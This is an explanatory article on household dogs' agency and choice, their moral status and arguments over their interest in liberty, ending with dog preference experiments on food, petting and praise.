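# Can household dogs make meaningful choices? Agency, ownership and moral status

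## What a household dog is, and what counts as a choice

People domesticated the dog, *Canis familiaris*, some 15,000 to 30,000 years ago, before any other species, and it is now the most abundant carnivore in the world. *If they could choose* (Griss, Riemer and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimate of 900 million dogs and classes 15 to 25% of them, or 135 to 225 million, as pets. Most of the others are free-roaming, which means they move about unconfined and unsupervised, whether or not they have an owner. A household dog lives in its owner's home and goes out mostly when the owner lets it.

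All of these numbers are uncertain. For the total, Griss and colleagues cite the ecologist Matthew Gompper, who extrapolated from hundreds of local estimates. In *One billion dogs*, he gives the result as 986,913,500 and calls it inexact. *Disconnected Lives* (Grynkiewicz, Reinholz and Imbir, 2026) gives a range of 700 million to more than a billion, with 75 to 80% of dogs living free or only loosely owned.

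The share of dogs that are pets is less certain than the total number of dogs. *Developmental programming in dogs* puts the 2023 dog population at about 106 million in Europe and 90 million in the United States. If most of those are pets, they account for nearly all of the estimated 135 to 225 million pet dogs, even without counting those in countries such as Brazil and Japan. *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets* gives a much higher figure of 471 million dogs with human guardians in 2018, which would be about half of all dogs.

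Some of this disagreement probably comes from what people count as a pet. *Population Demographics of Owned Dogs in Greater Bangkok* found in a survey that owners let 66% of their dogs roam, about three-quarters of them at all hours. Griss and colleagues report that in most surveys from Africa, Asia and Latin America, no more than a fifth of free-roaming dogs lack an owner, though studies found 40% in Bangladesh and 61.5% in India. Ownership and confinement are therefore separate, and *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management* classifies dogs by both. A household dog is both owned and confined.

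The owner decides much of such a dog's life. The Swiss family dogs that Griss and colleagues studied lived in houses or flats and could leave only when someone took them for a walk, though some could use a small garden. Their owners also decided whether they would breed. Most of them were neutered, compared with one dog in the Guatemalan sample and two in the Indonesian sample. Owners also mostly control a dog's company, since most pet dogs in industrialised cities live without another dog. A second review, *Entangled Bonds* (2026) by Grynkiewicz, Reinholz and Imbir, argues that as owners become more protective, dogs lose everyday choices about where to go, whom to meet and when to break off an encounter. The law generally treats a dog as property and leaves most of these decisions to the owner.

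### Three separate questions

Asking whether a household dog makes meaningful choices runs together three things that need separate answers.

One question is whether dogs choose at all. A dog that walks to the left-hand bowl may want what is in it, may always turn left, or may be responding to a glance from the person holding the bowls. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

Another question is whether a choice counts when someone else has set the options. Franks (2019) points out in *What do animals want* that an animal in a preference test can pick only from what the experimenter offers, and cannot indicate that something better is missing. Adding an option can even reverse a ranking. An animal may prefer A to B when those are the only two, but prefer B to both A and C once C is added. Franks also raises a deeper worry, that people have shaped what animals want. Breeders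 selected for docile animals that would not flee, and then for greyhounds that want to run, terriers that want to chase and retrievers that want to fetch. Franks imagines a pig engineered to want to live in a gestation stall, the narrow crate in which some farms confine pregnant sows, and asks whether such a pig would have good welfare.

Having options set by someone else does not by itself rule out choice. People do not set all their own options either, and someone who orders from a short menu still chooses a meal. The household dog's situation is unusual because one person controls its food, company, movements and often its fertility.

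The last question is whether a dog's moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, depends on its ability to make choices. A dog that never chose anything could still feel pain, and on many philosophical accounts that is enough for moral status. On others, autonomy adds to that status.

### Agency, preference, choice and control

The working vocabulary comes from animal welfare science, the study of how animals fare in human care. Its authors agree on most of it, but they differ over agency, as the philosophers Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction*, make visible by setting three definitions side by side:

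- For Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, agency is the capacity for voluntary, self-generated, goal-directed behaviour that the animal is motivated to perform.
- For Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, it is the ability to engage successfully with the environment beyond satisfying immediate needs, for instance by developing skills or acquiring information.
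- For Špinka (2019), in *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare*, it is "inner-motivated behavioural engagement with the environment".

A thirsty dog that walks to its water bowl is exercising agency under the first and third definitions, but not under the second, because it is only meeting an immediate need. A dog that scratches all afternoon at a door nobody opens satisfies Littlewood and colleagues' 2023 definition, because it is acting voluntarily and towards a goal, but it is hardly engaging successfully with anything.

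This report uses the broader definition of agency, which is the capacity to act from one's own motives towards a goal, whether or not the goal is reached. This definition is more useful for household dogs because it separates what a dog can do from what its owner allows.

Špinka also divides agency into four levels, each of which presupposes the ones below it. At the lowest level, an animal is passive or merely reacts, as when a dog startles at a bang. Action-driven agency is the pursuit of something the animal wants now, such as food or safety. In competence-building agency, the animal explores, plays or learns, gaining skills and information for later rather than an immediate benefit. Aspirational agency means pursuing long-term goals through planning and reflection on one's own past. Špinka thinks that rudiments of this top level exist in various animals but that it is much less prominent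 in them than the two middle levels. Most of what people observe in dogs belongs to those middle levels and should not be taken as evidence that dogs have life plans.

A preference is a disposition to take one option over another when both are available. Preferences are usually relative, as *Welfare Through Competence* notes, so a dog that picks one of two kennels may dislike both. The time an animal spends with something also doesn't show by itself how much the animal wants it. Englund and Cronin describe research in which American minks spent 300% more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths when they had access to both. But the minks worked much harder to reach the bath, and their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose only when experimenters denied them the bath.

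Englund and Cronin define choice as selecting from more than one alternative. Control is the ability to produce a wanted result predictably. They consider choice the main means of control, but a dog can choose without having control, for example when it selects one of two buttons that aren't connected to anything.

The best-known evidence of what a lack of control does comes from experiments on dogs. Seligman and Maier repeatedly gave dogs electric shocks that they could not escape. Later, when the dogs could escape, they did not try. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. It matters when interpreting any dog's behaviour, because a dog may do nothing even when it has an option and good reason to take it.

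A dog can also exercise control by doing nothing. Littlewood and colleagues (2023) count a dog that ignores an offered toy as exercising agency, because it is deciding whether to interact. This dog may look like the helpless one, but they differ in whether acting has worked for them before.

### Options that lead to the same result

The strictest statement about what makes a choice genuine comes from a revision of the Five Provisions, a widely used list of what carers should supply to animals. In *Updating the Five Provisions*, Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor (2026) rename the fourth provision from "Appropriate Behaviour" to "Appropriate Choices". They argue that an animal can show plenty of behaviour while having no real opportunity to act on its own motives.

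They attach two requirements to the word "appropriate". The difficulty must suit the animal, because trivial choices do not engage it and impossible ones frustrate it. The animal must also have genuine control, from which they conclude: "Options that do not lead to different consequences are not genuine choices." An animal whose efforts to change its surroundings have no effect is not choosing meaningfully, however varied its behaviour. So a carer can give an animal agency only by arranging conditions in which its actions make a difference.

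Some experimental results are hard to reconcile with this. Englund and Cronin collect studies in which pigeons, rats and monkeys preferred having two options to having one, although the reward was the same either way. In another study, monkeys could pick an icon that let them order their own tasks or one that let a computer set the order. They preferred to set the order themselves, even when the computer copied an order they had picked before. These animals seem to value choosing even when it gains them nothing further.

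But that finding is about what animals like, and mostly about primates. It gives no reason to think that a pick between two identical outcomes expresses a want about the outcome or gives the animal any say in what happens next. The 2026 requirement still works as a test of influence, even if it is too strict as an account of what animals enjoy.

### Four conditions for a meaningful choice

A dog's choice will count as meaningful when four things are true of it:

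1. The options differ in their results.
2. The dog's own wants decide between them.
3. The result follows from what the dog does.
4. People respect a refusal.

This is a working standard for this reference, and none of the sources above states it in this form. The first and third conditions come from the 2026 argument about consequences and control. The second comes from the idea, common to the definitions of agency, that the behaviour must start with the animal's own motives.

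The fourth comes from both welfare science and philosophy. In welfare science, Littlewood and colleagues (2023) hold that when trainers teach animals to cooperate with handling, the animal should be able to withdraw at any time. The philosophers Browning and Veit discuss a project in which pet parrots chose which other parrot to video-call, and they remark that the parrots being called could not decline, though it would be simple to add that option. The underlying idea is that an animal's compliance is poor evidence of acceptance if the animal cannot refuse.

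All four conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

### A dog at the door

When a dog scratches at the back door, most owners would say it is choosing to go out. What would have to be true for them to be right?

The options have to lead to different outcomes. If the owner opens the door at seven every evening whatever the dog does, scratching at the door at five to seven makes almost no difference compared with lying on the rug. Scratching at three in the afternoon might make a considerable difference. The dog also has to be realistically able to stay in, which a dog with a full bladder barely is.

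For a dog's behavior to count as a choice, the dog's own wants must determine it. A dog scratching at the door may want the garden, relief, escape from the vacuum cleaner, or its owner. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* describes an experiment in which Feuerbacher and Wynne used button-pressing and pawing as stand-ins for the things dogs do to reach their owners, and found that access to the owner was itself a reward. It would therefore help to check whether the dog goes through the door when it opens, and whether it still goes when the owner stays inside. The same source suggests measuring how strongly a dog wants something by counting how many times it presses a button before giving up, and scratches could be counted the same way. If a terrier scratches to get at a squirrel, breeders helped shape that want, but it is still the dog's own and still the reason it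 goes to the door.

The door also has to open reliably, and because the dog scratched. If the owner gets up only one time in ten, the dog has very little control. A dog flap would give it nearly complete control over that one door. If scratching fails for months, the dog may stop, and the owner could easily mistake its silence for contentment.

Finally, the dog has to be free to change its mind. If it puts its nose out, finds rain and turns back, a respectful owner shuts the door. If the owner clips on the lead and pulls instead, the owner has made the decision. Owners may still need to overrule a dog at times. Browning and Veit note that animals sometimes act on a short-term desire that later harms them, and that carers then have to limit the animals' options. Littlewood and colleagues (2026) give the example of cage rest after an injury. An owner who keeps a lame dog indoors may well be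 doing the right thing, but the dog has not chosen to stay in.

Even when all four conditions hold, a dog that scratches at the back door has chosen only between staying in the house and going out. Its scratching has no influence on much larger decisions, including where it lives and with whom, though *Toward more equal and mutual human-pet relations* reports the view that pets have a stake in those too.

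## Philosophical arguments about whether dogs are autonomous, and what depends on it

Smashing a vase may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the vase, because a vase has no moral status. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status and whether having it entitles the being to any freedom.

Both disputes involve autonomy, a word that covers two different capacities. Reflective autonomy is the capacity to form, revise and pursue one's own view of how to live, and hardly anyone credits dogs with it. Preference autonomy, a weaker notion from the American philosopher Tom Regan, means having preferences and being able to act to satisfy them. Few deny that dogs have this capacity.

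The theories are easier to compare if we ask whether anything is wrong with the life of an imaginary dog. Her kind and attentive owner feeds her before she is hungry, walks her on a short lead along the same route at the same hour each day, and picks her bed, her toys and the dogs she meets. She is healthy and content, but she never decides anything, and nothing she does alters what happens next.

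### Sentience, being the subject of a life, and reason

The least demanding theory bases moral status on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Its best-known defender is Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation* (1975). As Nieuwland (2020) reconstructs the argument, humans and animals share an interest in avoiding suffering, and anyone who respects that interest in humans has no good reason to disregard it in another species. Similar interests therefore get equal weight, so a dog's toothache counts as much as a comparable human toothache, even though a dog has no interest in voting.

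Dogs easily pass this test. Current disputes about sentience concern much stranger animals, and Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, rejects the idea that only vertebrates have the right kind of brain for it. The imaginary dog's sentience guarantees that pain, hunger and boredom would matter if she had them, but she has none of these, so it is hard to find a complaint on her behalf.

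Regan's criterion requires more than sentience, but it gives more protection to the animals that meet it. A "subject of a life" wants, believes, remembers and expects things, and its life can go better or worse for it regardless of its use to others. Regan argued that every such being has inherent value, so people may not treat it as a mere resource even when the benefits are large. Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, think most pets meet this condition, including dogs, hamsters, geckos and koi carp. On Regan's view, an owner could wrong the imaginary dog without hurting her, for instance by killing her painlessly because a holiday was coming up.

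Immanuel Kant set a far higher standard. He held that only rational beings, who can act on principles they give themselves, are ends in themselves. In his lectures on ethics he considered a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant said the man breaches no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge, but damages the humane feelings he owes to other people. Kant therefore condemned cruelty to dogs but denied them moral status, and on his view the imaginary dog's owner cannot wrong her.

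*Animal Normativity* (Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a growing openness among philosophers to the idea that animals have morality and social norms, after a long period in which almost all Western philosophers assumed they had neither. A dog that stops playing when its partner yelps may be following a norm, but this would not make it autonomous in Kant's sense, because it is not working out principles and binding itself to them.

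In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, keeps much of Kant's framework but reaches a different conclusion. She thinks Kant failed to distinguish two ways of being an end in itself. One is to be able to make moral laws with others and hold one another to them, which only rational beings can do. The other is to have a good that is worth pursuing for one's own sake, and Korsgaard argues that this covers animals. When people pursue food, comfort or company, they treat these things as truly worth having simply because they are good for the person who wants them. These things are good for people because people are animals, whose lives can go well or badly. Anyone who reasons this way about their own good is committed to the same view of a dog's.

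A traditional Kantian can resist the last step by saying that human ends matter because a rational being chose them. Korsgaard's answer fits ordinary experience better, since people in pain don't usually think their pain matters because they can reason. If Korsgaard is right, dogs have moral status, and what owners owe them depends on what is good for a dog. It remains open whether making choices is part of that good.

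Autonomy may also be a basis for moral status in its own right. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that an agent's autonomy could merit respect even if nothing could make its life go better or worse. A dog, which has feelings but no reflective autonomy, would then have moral status because of its feelings.

### Humans who lack reflective autonomy

Any theory that bases moral status on rationality has difficulty explaining the moral status of humans who lack it. Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, and Bauer and Svolba present it as a dilemma in *Justice at the Margins*. Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack rationality, so either people may own, neuter and eat them, or a lack of rationality doesn't justify treating animals that way.

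Carl Cohen, a defender of animal experiments, replied that a being's rights depend on the kind it belongs to. Humans characteristically make moral judgments, he argued, so even a human who cannot make them has the same rights as other humans. Bauer and Svolba find this arbitrary because it doesn't explain why other humans' abilities should determine how anyone may treat a human who lacks them.

Some philosophers try to repair the argument by saying that a human who never develops reason has suffered a misfortune, while a mouse has not, and that exploiting someone's misfortune seems especially wrong. But a painful experiment would harm the two equally. And exploiting the human is wrong only if that human already has a right against being used, which is what the appeal to misfortune is meant to establish.

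Bauer and Svolba prefer a social contract in which people agree on rules of justice without knowing what position they will occupy, as in John Rawls's veil of ignorance. These people would protect anyone in whom they could recognise themselves. A person can think that with worse luck they might have been born severely disabled but, according to Bauer and Svolba, cannot think that they might have been a cat. This explains why self-interested humans would protect one another. It does little to show that a dog matters less, because it depends on a fact about people, namely how far they can imagine themselves into other lives.

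The argument from marginal cases is good evidence that moral status does not require reflective autonomy, at least for anyone who is sure that infants have moral status. It doesn't show that dogs and infants have equal status, or that either is entitled to liberty.

### Cochrane's case that liberty is only a means

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane takes up liberty directly, and most later writers on the subject are answering him. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, assumes that people have direct obligations to animals and thinks animals can have rights. His claim is that for most animals liberty has no value apart from what it brings them. The argument has five steps:

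1. A being has an interest in something if its well-being depends on that thing. Well-being means how life goes for the individual, which is different from how good a specimen it is.
2. Liberty is good in itself for most adult humans, over and above the pleasure or satisfaction it brings.
3. This is because they have reflective autonomy.
4. Most animals do not have reflective autonomy.
5. So for most animals liberty is good only as a means to other things, such as avoiding suffering.

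Cochrane supports the second step with two examples. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life with a loving wife and good friends, but his wife and friends are actors in a television programme built around him. Most people think he would be better off free, even if the truth made him less happy. The other example is a slave raised to want only to serve her master. She gets what she wants, but most people still think freedom would be good for her.

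Cochrane points out that we already treat liberty as valuable in itself if we count only a self-governing person's pleasure, or only preferences that a person has formed freely. He concludes that Truman and the slave are both missing the chance to form and pursue a plan of their own.

For the fourth step, Cochrane says that reflective autonomy probably requires thoughts about one's own thoughts. He accepts that sentient animals have desires and make choices, but he sees little sign that most of them reflect on what they want and revise it. He leaves the question open for great apes, whales and dolphins, and recommends that states give them the benefit of the doubt, but he does not include dogs in this group.

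The conclusion still leaves many restrictions open to criticism. Cochrane says that animals in cramped cages have a strong interest in getting out, and that dogs suffer when people isolate them. He thinks the remedy is to regulate such treatment. In his view, keeping a well-treated pet is not harmful in itself, and the imaginary dog's life lacks nothing.

The third step of Cochrane's argument is the most doubtful. The examples of Truman and the slave show that liberty matters for beings with reflective autonomy, but Cochrane needs the stronger claim that it matters in itself *only* for them.

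### Why Cochrane thinks preference autonomy is not enough

One objection to the argument uses Regan's weaker notion of autonomy. If it is good for humans to be free to exercise their reflective autonomy, perhaps it is good for dogs to be free to exercise their preference autonomy. Cochrane accepts that many animals have preference autonomy but gives two reasons for rejecting the objection.

One is that pursuing a desire can be bad for an animal. Many dogs would eat until they were obese.

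He puts more weight on a comparison between a pet dog with a loving owner and a human slave with a kindly master. Neither is free, but the dog can still pursue food, comfort, company and exercise, so it fully exercises its preference autonomy. The slave cannot exercise her reflective autonomy because she cannot choose and lead her own life. He takes this to show that reflective autonomy, unlike preference autonomy, depends on liberty.

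This works quite well for an ordinary pet that trots to its bowl and brings its lead to the door, but not for the imaginary dog, who gets everything she wants without going after it. She never uses the ability to act on her preferences, which is half of Regan's definition. Cochrane would have to rely on the example of the greedy dog, which shows only that pursuing a desire sometimes does harm. Human freedom sometimes does harm too, yet he regards it as good in itself. He could say instead that getting what one wants is the whole benefit, but he would need a further argument for that.

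Cochrane also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Paul Taylor and Martha Nussbaum, that freedom is good for animals because it lets them live as their kind naturally does. A stag that fights over territory may be a better example of a stag, but fighting does it no good if it loses and dies of its wounds. By the same reasoning, we cannot infer what is good for a spaniel from how wolves live.

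### Freedom when the owner cannot know what the dog wants

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, accepts for the sake of argument that freedom matters to animals only as a means to other goods. He argues that people still cannot ignore freedom and supply those goods directly, because often nobody knows in advance what they are.

Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Carter. Two people want to be teachers. One has ten possible careers, and the other can teach or do nothing. Both become teachers, but the person with ten options was better placed, because people's wants change and people often misjudge what will suit them. Schmidt calls the value of having more options non-specific, meaning it does not reduce to the benefits of any particular option.

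The point about ignorance applies more strongly to dogs, since nobody can ask a dog what it would like. Dogs also differ from one another and change with age. An owner who plans everything has to get all of this right. Leaving some choices to the dog lets it correct the owner's mistakes.

Schmidt adds an argument from control, drawing on the design of Seligman and Maier's learned-helplessness experiments. Two groups of dogs received the same shocks, but only one group could press a panel that ended the shocks for both. The dogs that could press the panel recovered quickly, so the others became helpless because they lacked control, not just because of the shocks. This is good evidence that lacking control can itself harm a dog, but it concerns control over something painful. It is weaker evidence about a dog that has no influence over an endless supply of pleasant things.

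Schmidt also argues the reverse of Cochrane's fourth step. People tolerate a crowded train or an unpleasant medical procedure partly because they understand the reason for it. A dog in a travel crate doesn't understand why it is there, so its inability to reflect may make the restriction harder on it.

Schmidt's example of a better arrangement is Tommy, a dog on the street in Santiago de Chile where Schmidt lived as a student. A family fed Tommy, and he often slept at their house, but only when he chose to. He barked at passing cars, visited neighbours and had friends among the other dogs. Sometimes he met Schmidt at the top of the street and walked him home. Schmidt believes Tommy had better conditions for a good life than dogs without such freedom, though he offers this only as his impression of one dog.

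Schmidt concedes that a particular animal might need very little choice to be perfectly happy, so by his argument the imaginary dog has no complaint if her contentment is certain. But no real owner can be certain of that, and Schmidt is mainly concerned with how people should treat many animals over many years. He argues for a presumption in favour of freedom, which the need to prevent suffering can outweigh. He also suggests that a little more freedom may help an animal most when it has very little, as a dog with no choices does.

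### Whether power over a dog harms it

Valéry Giroux thinks Cochrane uses the wrong idea of liberty. In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), Giroux rejects positive liberty, which is control over one's own life, in favour of negative or republican liberty. Negative liberty is the absence of interference. Republican liberty is the absence of domination, and one agent dominates another if it can interfere at will, even if it never does. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone has negative liberty but not republican liberty. Giroux argues that a being needs only the capacity for agency to have an interest in liberty, and that a right to be free should protect this interest.

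Because dogs are agents, this view implies that the imaginary dog has a complaint no matter how happy she is. Giving her choices would not fully answer it, since an owner who opens the door whenever she scratches can stop doing so tomorrow. But answering the complaint need not mean sending dogs away. In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen also draw on republican theory, and they want to free animals from human domination without separating them from humans.

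Schmidt doubts that domination matters to animals in the way it matters to people. People who live under someone else's power usually know it, and they flatter, watch their words and worry. A dog doesn't know that its owner could give it away next week, so it is unclear why the dog should care about that power if the owner never uses it.

If domination is bad because the danger is real whether or not the dog knows about it, then it is bad because of the harm it may lead to, and freedom from domination is again a means, as Cochrane says. Agency gives a more direct reason to care about interference, because interference stops an agent from doing what it is trying to do. Giroux's case is therefore more convincing for negative liberty than for freedom from domination. The imaginary dog might still have a complaint, since her short lead and fixed timetable restrict her every day.

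### Wilcox's horse, and lives without a plan

*The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals* (Wilcox, 2021) describes a horse named Florence, the closest case in this literature to the imaginary dog. Florence lives on a nature reserve with a doting ranger who schedules every minute of her day. All her desires are satisfied, but she never chooses how, when or whether to satisfy them. Wilcox argues that if liberty is only a means to satisfaction, the ranger does nothing wrong, and may even be obliged to run her life if he judges better than she would.

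The same goes for smaller matters. Wilcox's dog Enzo likes to eat grass on walks, and it sometimes mildly upsets his stomach. If the discomfort outweighed the pleasure even slightly, an owner who cared only about Enzo's satisfaction would have to stop him every time.

Wilcox thinks this is mistaken, and he uses examples of humans who lack reflective autonomy to argue his case. James, a severely autistic man in residential care, loves the game Jenga but sometimes insists on sitting alone, which he enjoys much less. He also has a strong desire to do as he is told, so his support worker can make him more satisfied by ordering him to play, but Wilcox says she should not. He notes that the United Kingdom's Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects the right of people who cannot make important decisions to make other decisions, including unwise ones.

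To explain what James would lose, Wilcox compares two people who have no plan for their lives. Each day, both do whatever appeals to them, usually watching television or seeing friends. One could form a plan but has never considered it, and the other could not because of an intellectual disability. Wilcox argues that it would be odd to say that only one of them determines the course of their own life, when both act on whatever they want. He concludes that self-determination requires agency but not reflective autonomy.

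Wilcox compares someone with reflective autonomy to an architect who both designs and builds their own life. Someone without it can still build, but without a plan of the whole. If that is enough to make liberty valuable for a human, it should be enough for an animal, unless there is a morally relevant difference between them. An opponent might say that disabled people have their liberty as members of society and that animals are not members. Wilcox answers that nobody may restrict the liberty of a nomad who lives outside society either. Others would question whether dogs are outsiders, and Donaldson, Kymlicka and colleagues (2026), in *Political Animals*, debate whether animals should count as co-citizens.

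Wilcox therefore treats liberty as one component of a good life, whatever an animal feels about it, so the imaginary dog is worse off than she could be even though she will never notice. Wilcox thinks owners should give their dogs more say over when and where to walk, what to eat and where to sleep, and should leave Enzo to his grass. Owners may still step in to prevent significant harm, because an animal cannot weigh a serious risk.

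Cochrane anticipates the objection that some humans also lack reflective autonomy. He replies that people interfere with such humans all the time and are often right to, since it would be absurd to say that putting a baby in a nappy violates her interests. But this reply only covers interference that looks after someone, and ordering James to play Jenga doesn't protect him from anything. Anyone who thinks the order wrongs James therefore has a reason to reject Cochrane's third step, though a defender of Cochrane could say that they really dislike the support worker's manipulation and that James has lost nothing.

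Florence is a less clear example than she seems. Wilcox says that with more freedom she would form more specific desires, such as wanting to swim in a certain lake or be with one horse rather than another. If satisfying those desires would make her life better, then freedom helps her as a means, and Cochrane can agree. But if we stipulate that more freedom would bring her no extra satisfaction, it is much less obvious that she is missing anything.

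Cochrane could also object that Wilcox is presenting an ideal of how agents should live as something good for the animal, the same complaint he makes about the fighting stag. But he can make this objection only to a limited extent, because he already believes that liberty would benefit Truman without making him any happier. He therefore accepts that something can be good for an individual apart from how it feels.

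It may also matter how the imaginary dog became content. Owners and breeders shape what dogs want, as Franks's example of the engineered pig suggested. Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, argues that changing an animal's desires can harm it by undermining its agency, at least in cases such as brainwashing. If an owner had trained every other wish out of the dog, the dog's contentment would not excuse the training. Ordinary house training is much milder, and it is hard to say where the harm would begin.

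### Control over one's own experience

Healey and Pepper reach a conclusion close to Wilcox's with a different argument. The argument is part of their wider case against the institution of pet keeping, but it doesn't depend on that case. It starts from directive power, the power to control how another individual acts. Cochrane thinks such power is objectionable in itself only when its subject has reflective autonomy. Healey and Pepper reply that, even for humans, interference with life plans is only part of what is wrong with it.

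Here they rely on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues in an essay on people with permanent dementia that theories centred on life plans neglect "the basic value of being in control of one's experience". Nobody else can live through a person's experience for them, so it is fitting that they have a say in what it contains.

One of Shiffrin's examples is an adult deciding whether to eat a third chocolate bar. The adult may be a poor judge of whether to eat it, and eating it is not part of anyone's life plan, but other people still have no right to make the decision. Shiffrin's account explains why, while an account based on knowing one's own interests or carrying out a life plan struggles to. Healey and Pepper make the same point about touching someone's body without permission. People object to the touch immediately, whether or not it interferes with any plan.

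They then extend the point to animals. A dog also has a life that only it can live through, and it has preferences and can act on them. It cannot reflect on its desires, but that does not change its relation to its own experience. Healey and Pepper conclude that control over one's actions, experience and surroundings is itself part of well-being for any subject of a life. A sharp pull on the lead sets back a dog's interest in having this control, and so does arranging its life to leave few opportunities for control, as the imaginary dog's owner has done.

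The argument explains very well what is wrong with overriding a dog, but it is less secure when the dog is content. Shiffrin objects both to lacking control over one's experience and to having experiences imposed *against one's will*. A person who wants the chocolate bar suffers both if someone takes it away, whereas the imaginary dog suffers only the lack of control, because what her owner arranges is never contrary to what she wants. Healey and Pepper need the lack of control alone to be bad for her, and the chocolate bar example doesn't establish that. Some animals in Englund and Cronin's review liked having a choice for its own sake, which offers a little support. But none of them were dogs, and someone who thinks liberty is only a means would also count a preference for choosing.

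Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, so an owner should not let a dog decide whether to eat it. Healey and Pepper say that where traffic makes a lead necessary, this is only because people have made dogs live beside busy roads. That is a fair point about traffic, but dogs would misjudge some dangers anywhere, and Wilcox's exception for significant harm seems hard to avoid.

### What kind of agent a dog is

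These replies to Cochrane all rely on dogs being agents. Jeff Sebo's *Can Animals Share Agency?* gives the clearest account of what that involves, distinguishing two kinds of agency. A propositional agent acts on judgments about what there is reason to do, as when someone decides that they ought to have lunch and then eats a sandwich. A perceptual agent acts on experiences in which things appear as to-be-pursued or to-be-avoided, as when someone sees the sandwich and simply reaches for it. Sebo's dog Smoky eats things because he experiences them as to-be-eaten, never because he thinks he should.

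Sebo believes that only humans are propositional agents, because thinking about one's own reasons requires a special kind of language and thought. But humans also often act as perceptual agents. He argues in *Agency and Moral Status* (2017) that humans and other animals have the same kind of moral status insofar as they exercise the same kind of agency.

Sebo holds that perceptual agency does not give a dog a right to autonomy, by which he means a right to make informed decisions or give informed consent. This is one reason some people look instead for a dog's assent, which is behaviour that shows it accepts what is happening. But Sebo thinks perceptual agency is enough for rights to life, liberty and property. Cochrane ties the right to liberty to autonomy, whereas on Sebo's view a dog can have a claim to liberty even if it cannot plan its life. *Can Animals Share Agency?* assumes these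 rights without arguing for them, so it adds little to the case against Cochrane on this point.

It is more useful for describing what happens during a walk. Sebo thinks he and Smoky really walk together, because each responds to the other. If Smoky turns left, Sebo feels a pull to go left too, or tries to change Smoky's mind, and Smoky checks that Sebo is still with him. They may have different ideas of the outing, and Sebo suggests that for Smoky it may be a tour of all the good places to pee. He admits that this involves some speculation about Smoky's mind. The imaginary dog and her owner don't walk together in this sense, whatever is in her mind, because her owner never responds to where she wants to go.

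Sebo's account also gives us reason to doubt that she is content. For a perceptual agent, noticing an interesting smell across the road involves being drawn towards it. A dog on a fixed route and a short lead will pass dozens of such smells. If she still feels drawn to them, she is frustrated several times a day, and Cochrane himself would count that against her owner. Otherwise she has stopped feeling the pull, and may look as calm as a dog that has everything it wants.

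## Experiments that let dogs choose between options

A calm dog may have everything it wants or may have stopped trying, and watching it won't show which. Experimenters therefore offer a dog two things at once and record which it goes to first and how long it stays. They swap the positions between trials because some dogs have a favourite side. In *Dogs' social susceptibility is differentially affected by various dog–Human interactions*, Kis, Tóth and colleagues (2024) had to exclude 15 dogs that went to the same side on all 12 trials. Those dogs got food each time, but what was on the plates did not affect where they went.

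### Food, petting and praise

Feuerbacher and Wynne (2014), in *Most domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) prefer food to petting*, let each dog move between two people. Standing near one got the dog food, and standing near the other got it petted. Each dog had five sessions of five minutes. The feeder gave food continuously in the first session, at most once every 15 seconds in the second, at most once a minute in the third, not at all in the fourth, and continuously again in the fifth.

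Dogs generally preferred food while it was plentiful and spent less time with the person feeding them as the food ran out. Shelter dogs switched readily to the person who petted them, but many pet dogs in a familiar place ignored that person even when the food had stopped. Pet dogs behaved more like shelter dogs when their owner petted them in an unfamiliar room. Dogs probably value petting more when they have had little of it or are uneasy.

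The comparison was also uneven, since the pet dogs had gone at least an hour without food but no more than ten minutes without their owners. To correct for this, Isernia, Wynne and colleagues (2022), in *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation to their owner/caregiver*, tested ten dogs at home after at least four hours without food or their owner. The owner came back, put the dog's normal meal on the floor and stood two metres from it, and the dog had one minute to do as it liked.

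Over four trials each, the dogs went to the owner first 70% of the time, which could be chance with so few dogs, and they split their time about evenly between owner and food. Six hand-reared wolves, given a choice between a familiar caregiver and sausage, went to the food first 75% of the time. The wolves normally ate only three times a week, so their stronger interest in food may have had little to do with being wolves. Individual dogs also differed widely, with some spending all their time with the owner and others all of it at the bowl.

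Isernia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2014 data and found that the length of a test can change its result. In a familiar place, pet dogs spent less than 10% of the five-minute session with their owner, but 44% of the first minute. A dog that greets its owner and then settles down to eat satisfies two wants, which neither percentage shows.

In *Shut up and pet me!* (2015), Feuerbacher and Wynne let dogs choose between a person who petted them and one who only praised them. The dogs preferred petting, whether the people were strangers or their owners. Vetstreet's *Study Finds Dogs Prefer Petting to Praise* reports that this experiment used 42 dogs and that a second, which offered one kind of attention at a time, used 72. In the second experiment, dogs stayed no closer to a person who praised them than to one who ignored them, and they showed no sign of tiring of petting over eight three-minute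 sessions. An owner who offers a dog a biscuit or kind words may therefore be giving it only one option it values.

Dogs value other dogs as well. Ferrans, Hare and McHenry (2026), in *Adult companion dogs allocate social proximity toward owners over household dogs*, let 31 dogs wander an arena while software tracked their positions. The dogs spent more time near their owner than near a dog from the same household. They also spent more time near either companion than near a familiar toy, but not more than near food.

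### What a ranking leaves out

A test with two options shows which one a dog prefers at that time and in that place, and an experimenter can rank more options by running several such tests. *Food preferences of similarly raised and kept captive dogs and wolves* (2018) found that both species chose dry food less often than meat, chicks or sausage, whether or not they had just eaten. Many pet dogs eat dry food every day, but finishing the bowl when nothing else is offered doesn't show that they like it.

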